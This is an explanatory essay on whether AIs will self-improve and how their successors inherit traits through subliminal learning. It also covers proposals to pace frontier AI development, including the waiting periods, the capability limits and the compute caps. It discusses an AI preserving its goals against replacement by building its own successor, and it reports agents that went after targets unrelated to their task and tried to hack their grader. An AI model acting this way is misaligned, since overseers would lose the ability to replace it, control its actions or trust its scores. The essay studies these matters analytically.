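The legal scholar Peter Salib saw some hope in this difficulty. Classic arguments for AI risk assume that capable AIs with goals will try to improve themselves. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argued that their incentives are less simple, because an AI has the same reason people do to fear building a more capable machine that doesn't share its goals. Suppose an AI wants to cure diseases and could build a machine ten times better at medicine. If that machine cared about something else, it might take the first AI's computers, and fewer diseases would be cured than if the AI had built nothing.

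An AI couldn't avoid the risk by changing itself instead of building a successor. If the change altered its goals, Salib argued, the new version would try to keep the new ones. To foresee this drift and stop just before it began, the AI would probably have to solve interpretability, the problem of working out what the numbers in a neural network do.

Salib's conclusion depends on which abilities AIs acquire first. On a podcast from Lawfare, which published his paper, he said the danger is "somewhat lower" if AIs can understand the risk of self-improvement before they can improve themselves. If they can improve themselves first, they may do so without realising the risk. An AI that had already learned to pass on its goals reliably would have little reason not to improve itself.

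One reply is that an AI can become much more powerful without changing its goals. It could run faster or use more chips, which would be enough for what Bostrom called weak superintelligence. An AI with a simple goal might also find it easier to check that a successor shared that goal. Human values are complicated, so AIs that hold them, which people would most like to see improve, could have the most reason to hesitate before building a successor.

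Competition could also make improvement the safer choice for an AI trying to preserve its goals. Suppose an AI's developer will replace it in six months with a model that has a 20% chance of sharing its goals. If the AI could build its own successor with a 60% chance of sharing them, refusing would make its goals less likely to survive. A rival AI about to become much stronger would create similar pressure.

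Finally, an AI without lasting goals has none to protect by refusing to build a successor, and Estep thinks today's language models are like this. Even if he is wrong, Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, so any reluctance it has hasn't stopped it from helping build its successors. If some AIs did refuse, developers would probably use others that didn't.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, also argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. It adds that they may not change in ways people would like. Salib's argument is therefore most convincing for an AI that has stable goals, understands the risk, faces no rivals and can decide for itself whether to improve itself. At present people make that decision, so an AI's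 caution would matter mainly if it led the AI to warn them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A successor might also inherit traits that nobody meant to pass on. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers. They then trained another copy of the same model, which had not been told about owls, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. Before this training, the model, GPT-4.1 nano, named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time. Afterwards, the trained copy did so more than 60% of the time.

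Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to ordinary questions. They then removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its number lists. The student still gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of harmless teachers. Traits also passed through computer code and written solutions to mathematics problems.

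A model that only read the numbers in its instructions did not pick up the preference for owls, so the numbers don't seem to contain a coded message. Cloud and colleagues helped explain this by proving that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step of training on anything the teacher produces moves the student towards the teacher in general, or at least not away from it. The trait usually did not pass on when teacher and student came from different underlying models.

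This limits the danger and suggests a remedy, because a laboratory could break the condition on which the effect seems to depend by training each new model from fresh random weights. The condition would still hold if the laboratory repeatedly updated a single model using data written by earlier versions. Filtering that data for harmful content would then be poor protection against a hidden flaw, and the laboratory would also need to record which model had produced the data, much as Rana and Singh propose for AI lineages.

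The experiments followed simple traits from one teacher to one student, so they don't show whether a flaw would fade or grow over ten generations. They are good evidence that people can inspect everything a successor learns from and still miss something it inherits. They give little reason to think a machine could preserve its goals this way, because the student picked up even the preference for owls only partly.

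### Asking for the means to slow down

If people can't fully predict or check a successor, they might give themselves more time to examine it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case it becomes necessary. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request for an international effort on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

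They wanted the government's help because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory gains by racing whether or not its rivals slow down, even if all would prefer that everyone slowed down. An agreement could solve this only if each laboratory could check that the others were keeping to it.

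The open letter from frontier lab employees asked for tools to slow AI development, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and companies could endorse it without giving anything up. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz still thought the request important, because companies and governments that wait until they need such tools may find it too late to build them. If the effort succeeded, somebody would still have to decide when to use the tools.

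In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for thinking the time had come (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, he was alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the entire internet.

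Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and he believed even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

Others questioned whether he should be the one to set the pace. Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that competition was making AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules written by the leading company could easily favor that company. This is a good reason to have governments and outside experts set and enforce the limits, but it doesn't show that development should go faster.

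### A waiting period between generations

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made a more specific proposal, outlining a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The rule would set a minimum generation time, so the loop could not keep speeding up without limit.

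A 60-day wait before using each new model would delay progress by less than 60 days, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research three times as fast as people working alone, and the new one makes it four times as fast. During the wait, the laboratory does 180 days' worth of human research instead of 240. The new model could make up the missing 60 days' worth in 15 days, so the wait delays progress by 15 days. If the new model made research twelve times as fast, the delay would be 45 days. The delay is therefore longest after a big jump in ability, when people most need the time.

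Two analyses estimated the total delay, both using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated how much later AI would fully automate AI research and how much later it could do nearly all office work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated how much later superintelligence would arrive.

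| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

These figures come from a single model, and Lifland warns that his are highly uncertain. He also assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement, but a company might avoid it by releasing a series of models, none "significantly" better than the last. Even so, it is hard to answer Gould and Bostock's main objection that a 60-day wait would provide about four months, when Amodei wanted an extra year or two.

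Anthropic itself adopted only a 14-day wait, as an experiment. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Lifland estimated that the delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continued.

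The mathematician Olle Häggström was much harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumed six more generations before AI escaped human control, so a 14-day wait at each one would delay the escape by at most 84 days. He had earlier compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei responds to such calls by arguing that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first.

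The case for a waiting period seems stronger if its main purpose is inspection. Sixty days would give testers a chance to find a fault before the new model had written code or training data for the next one. That chance is worth having because the subliminal learning results suggest that a fault may be much harder to find once a successor has inherited it. Evaluators inside the company could also check fairly easily that the rule was followed, by looking at which model had worked on which project.

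They could not guarantee that the tests would find the fault, and the public would still depend on what the company let them publish. When Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment, METR was at least free to say so and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. A wait also doesn't stop people from approving a model because they can't tell whether it is safe.

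### Limits on capability and on computing

OpenAI proposed limiting what AI can do as well as how fast it improves. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote with the company in November 2026, calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that laboratories adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

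In principle, this could match the length of a pause to the time researchers need, which a fixed wait can't do. If they needed five years to learn how to monitor the next level of AI, development would stop at the limit for five years. If they needed a month, little time would be lost. But this depends on measuring both capability and understanding. Kaplan doubts pretraining loss as a measure partly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A laboratory could therefore stay below the limit and still make its models far more capable during that stage.

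Understanding is even harder to measure. Lifland expects bitter disputes over whether a model is safe enough, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He still thinks governments should have the power to block dangerous models, since companies would otherwise judge their own. But he would rather cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research, a limit that doesn't require anyone to predict what a model will do.

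A cap on computing for capabilities research has to define which work counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want companies to be free to use the rest of their computing for safety research and for serving customers. Because a company could then relabel its capabilities research as safety work, they would count doubtful cases against the cap and, if disputes continued, allow fewer exemptions. The cap would reduce the number of experiments and AI researchers a company could run, but it would not prevent a new algorithm from getting more out of the same chips.

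All these limits also have to cover enough of the world's developers. Amodei hopes that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices. Mowshowitz, who doubts that Anthropic's safety standards are adequate, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that by staying in the lead, Anthropic also encourages the others to race. A national law could bind every laboratory in the country, but not those abroad. Amodei wants the United States to work with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate a slowdown in both countries. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast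 as needed to stay ahead.
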